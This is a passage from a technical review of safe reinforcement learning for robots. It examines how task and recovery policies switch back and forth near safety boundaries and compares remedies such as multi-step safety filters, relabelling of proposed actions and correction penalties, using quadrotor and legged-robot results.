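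### Reports from learned zones

Wang and colleagues found that the robot could get stuck moving back and forth in front of an obstacle even after the policies had converged. They say this usually happens in harder tasks, where the obstacle lies between the robot and its target. If the obstacle is behind the robot, the recovery policy pushes the robot towards the target. Both policies then move it in the same direction, which the researchers say speeds up learning.

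*SEVI* also reports repeated switching early in training. Shithil and Liu attribute it to a task policy that keeps proposing actions the critic rejects. They list the switching as a limitation and leave improving it to future work. SEVI has no hysteresis, since the task policy loses control when its proposals fail certain thresholds and regains it as soon as they meet the same thresholds.

Shithil and Liu infer from the falling intervention rate in one USB training run that switching became rarer. The evidence is indirect, because a few long interventions can produce the same rate as many short ones. A falling rate does limit how much switching is possible, though, since every takeover uses at least one recovery step. After 175 minutes of that run, the robot needed 7.6 seconds per attempt, compared with 11.4 seconds with the point-estimate critic. Less back-and-forth movement may explain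 part of the difference, but Shithil and Liu didn't count switches.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* reports the same problem with a hand-defined recovery zone. If the task policy regains control as soon as the robot leaves the zone, frequent switching hinders exploration. To reduce the switching, the method simulates the task policy for w steps, using an approximate model of the robot, and hands back control only if the simulated robot stays out of the zone.

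In the one-dimensional example, looking two steps ahead leads to a handover at 0.7, as with the other two rules. Looking w steps ahead gives a cycle of 2(w + 1) steps, so while the task policy keeps heading straight for the goal, a longer look-ahead slows the cycle but doesn't end it. If the task policy has learned to turn aside, the simulation shows this and the task policy regains control at once, whereas a fixed waiting time would delay it unnecessarily.

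The paper reports that its method uses the recovery policy fewer times than Recovery RL does. The two methods also have different triggers for switching to that policy, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the look-ahead.

### A longer horizon in safety filters

The best measurements of chattering come from safety filters that use a model of the system. They show what happens when a controller keeps driving the system toward the zone's boundary, and which remedies help. Because these filters compute their zones instead of learning them, the measurements don't establish how often errors in a learned critic cause chattering.

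A model predictive safety filter checks whether a proposed input still leaves some safe sequence of inputs afterwards. If it doesn't, the filter applies the closest input that does. The standard version considers only the size of the next correction, so it can let a drone come very close to the boundary of the safe zone before it makes a large correction, and then let the controller steer the drone back toward the boundary.

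Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, made the filter minimise corrections over the next M steps:

Σ 0.85^j · ‖π(x_j) − u_j‖², summed over j = 0, …, M − 1

Here x_j is the predicted state j steps ahead, π(x_j) is the input the controller would propose there, and u_j is the input the filter plans to apply. With M = 1, this is the standard filter. A larger M lets the filter make small corrections early to avoid large ones later. Changing M does not affect the safety conditions, so the guarantee stays the same.

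The researchers first tested this on a simulated cart balancing a pole, with a very accurate model. The standard filter still chattered, so chattering doesn't require model error. They then flew a small quadrotor, the Crazyflie 2.0, with a conventional, non-learning controller. The controller was set to follow a path extending 1.5 m to either side of the centre, but the drone had to stay within 0.75 m of the centre. The table shows averages over five flights.

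| Filter | Rate of change of the input | Overall size of corrections | Largest correction | Corrected steps, out of 497 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.59 | – | – | – |
| M = 1 | 30.26 | 2.96 | 0.46 m | 76 |
| M = 2 | 23.21 | 2.89 | 0.45 m | 81 |
| M = 5 | 13.69 | 2.51 | 0.42 m | 175 |
| M = 10 | 6.18 | 2.03 | 0.30 m | 194 |
| M = 1 with smoothing | 15.86 | 2.67 | 0.44 m | 299 |

The first measure divides each change in the input by the length of a time step, squares the results, adds them up and takes the square root. Chattering raises it, but so does any other jerky control. The second measure combines the corrections from all steps in the same way.

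Increasing the horizon M from 1 to 10 cut the rate of change by 80% and reduced the oscillation near the boundary from 16.3 to 3.6 cm. The filter corrected more than twice as many steps, but the typical correction fell from roughly 34 cm to 15 cm. This estimate divides the overall size of the corrections by the square root of their number, and it is a distance because the input is a target position. Counting interventions alone would therefore make the longer horizon look worse.

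The version in the last row adds a penalty on every change in the input, including safe changes. This also reduced chattering, but the filter then intervened in 60% of steps. In a simulation with a fast but safe movement, only this version altered the controller's inputs.

A longer horizon didn't let the drone use more of the permitted space. According to the paper, the filtered flights stayed well away from the position limits because the model was uncertain and the speed limit was strict. Like hysteresis, the longer horizon smoothed the drone's movement without making the boundary more accurate.

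Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also explain how switching can cause violations. The guarantee holds only if the model's error stays below a known bound, which engineers estimate from test movements. If those tests don't include rapid changes of input, the model may be much less accurate during chattering. The drone could then cross a limit even though every input passed the filter's check. This follows from the filter's assumptions, but the experiments don't demonstrate a violation caused this way.

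A recovery policy trained mostly on calm movements might have the same weakness. It would be least reliable when rapid switching creates situations that its training data didn't contain.

### Recording the proposed action

Hysteresis and longer horizons change how the system responds to a refused action. The task policy can also learn to propose a different action, and whether it does depends partly on what its training data record.

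Suppose the recovery policy replaces a step forward with a step back. If the task policy is trained on the step back and its result, it never learns what happens when it proposes a step forward. Thananjeyan and colleagues warn that it may then keep proposing the same action. Recovery RL therefore pairs the proposed action with the recovery action's result, which they call relabelling.

Adding a detour to the one-dimensional example shows the effect of relabelling. From position 1.0, the agent can go around the zone and reach the goal in 12 steps. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, and a reward loses 1% of its value for each step of delay, so the detour is worth 0.99 to the power of 11, or about 0.90. Without relabelling, the task policy may keep rating a step forward at 1, because the goal looks one step away and no data contradict this. With relabelling, it learns that proposing a step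 forward takes the agent back to position 0.9. Even if the agent then returns to 1.0 and takes the detour, it has lost two steps, so the proposal is worth only 0.88, less than taking the detour immediately.

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested relabelling on Object Extraction by removing it from the full method, and the agent then rarely completed the task. This result supports their explanation, but it comes from one task, and they measured successes and violations, not how often control switched.

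Relabelling isn't always necessary, since SEVI did well while training on executed actions. Its task policy learns from 50 successful demonstrations as well as the recovery policy's corrections, so the data may contain enough good alternatives even though they never include the result of a refused proposal.

The value of relabelling also depends on what triggers takeover. *SafeExplorer* argues that relabelling adds noise or bias when the task policy learns by PPO. In SafeExplorer's method, takeover depends only on the robot's posture, so every proposal inside the zone leads to the same recovery, and the data can't show which proposal was better. In Recovery RL, takeover also depends on the proposed action, so a different proposal in the same state may be allowed. The data can then show, for example, that turning aside works better than going forward.

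### Penalising corrections

Relabelling does not train the task policy to choose a safe proposal over an unsafe one that the filter corrects to the same action, because both earn the same reward and lead to the same next state. Even a task policy that satisfies the no-loss theorem for perfect filters in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* could therefore keep proposing unsafe actions. This limitation matters most for filters that change an action as little as possible.

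Penalizing corrections gives the agent a reason to avoid proposing actions that will be refused. In the detour example, the difference between 0.90 and 0.88 is small enough for a learned estimate to miss. A penalty of 0.1 for each refused proposal lowers the value of stepping forward from 0.88 to about 0.78. The legged-locomotion method combines such a penalty with storing the proposed action, subtracting 1 from the reward at every step under the recovery policy.

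Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured the effects of such penalties. They subtracted α times the squared size of each correction from the reward. They also kept the filter on during training, stored the proposed actions, and started every episode from a state that the filter could keep safe. For comparison, they trained agents without any of these changes, and subtracted β from the reward of some of these agents for each step that violated a constraint. All agents learned by PPO in simulation, then flew a Crazyflie along a figure-eight partly outside the permitted area. Every flight used a safety filter, including flights by agents that had trained without one.

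| Training | Return in flight | Rate of change of the input in flight | Training steps in violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 263.5 ± 7.7 | 237.3 ± 15.9 | 47.7 ± 14.6% |
| No filter, β = 1 | 311.7 ± 4.4 | 143.8 ± 5.0 | 14.3 ± 12.8% |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 314.2 ± 9.7 | 234.8 ± 13.0 | 11.9 ± 10.9% |
| Filter, α = 1 | 316.1 ± 1.4 | 199.9 ± 6.0 | 6.3 ± 7.5% |
| Filter, α = 10 | 305.5 ± 0.8 | 154.0 ± 8.7 | 2.7 ± 3.0% |

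The highest possible return was 375. The rates of change can't be compared with those from the 2023 flights, because here the inputs were tilt angles.

Compared with training without a filter or penalty, the largest correction penalty cut the rate of change by 35%, from 237 to 154, and training violations from 47.7% to 2.7%. These two improvements seem to come from different parts of the method. With α = 0.1, violations had already fallen to 11.9%, but the flights were no smoother than without the filter, and they became smoother only with larger penalties.

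Penalizing violations instead of corrections also led to smooth flight. Agents trained this way, without a filter, flew at least as smoothly as those with α = 10 and had a slightly higher return, but they violated constraints in 14.3% of training steps, about five times as often. The largest correction penalty reduced the return by about 3% compared with α = 1.

The filter didn't prevent every violation during training. The researchers had allowed it to exceed the limits slightly when it could find no other solution, and they trained with random variations in the drone's dynamics. Because the measured model errors included many outliers, they had also based the filter on an error of 0.0515 rather than the measured maximum of 0.1267. A computed zone can therefore also be too small if its model is less accurate than the designer assumes.

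To test whether the task policies had stopped proposing unsafe actions, the researchers trained agents in a separate simulation to fly a three-dimensional figure-eight, then ran them with the filter on and off. With α = 0.1, the return fell from 212.6 to 11.2 without the filter, so the task policy had come to depend on correction. With α = 1 it fell from 214.1 to 31.2, and with α = 10 it was 210.7 in both cases. All these agents had trained with the filter and on their proposed actions, so training this way was not enough to make them fly well without the filter. The agents with larger penalties still violated constraints with it off, though less often.

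This dependence may be weaker in Recovery RL, where the recovery policy often undoes the agent's progress, so a refused proposal already delays the task. A filter that changes an action only slightly may preserve most of the progress, so the task policy can rely on it with little delay.

Wang and colleagues tried giving the task policy a bonus in risky states, instead of a penalty, that grows as its proposed action gets closer to the recovery action. They report that this significantly reduced violations in a robot navigation task. They also prove that with a large enough bonus, the proposal with the highest immediate reward approaches the recovery action in risky states and stays the best task action elsewhere.

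That result doesn't guarantee that the back-and-forth movement will stop. In the one-dimensional example, an agent that follows it would step forward at 0.9 and propose a step back at 1.0. The two policies would no longer disagree, but the agent would keep moving between the same two points. It could even learn to return to the zone to collect the bonus again.

A penalty on corrections would stop that movement, because an agent that stays at 0.9 avoids the penalty. But if there is no detour, the agent still never reaches the goal. The intervention rate would fall to zero while the boundary remained in the wrong place.
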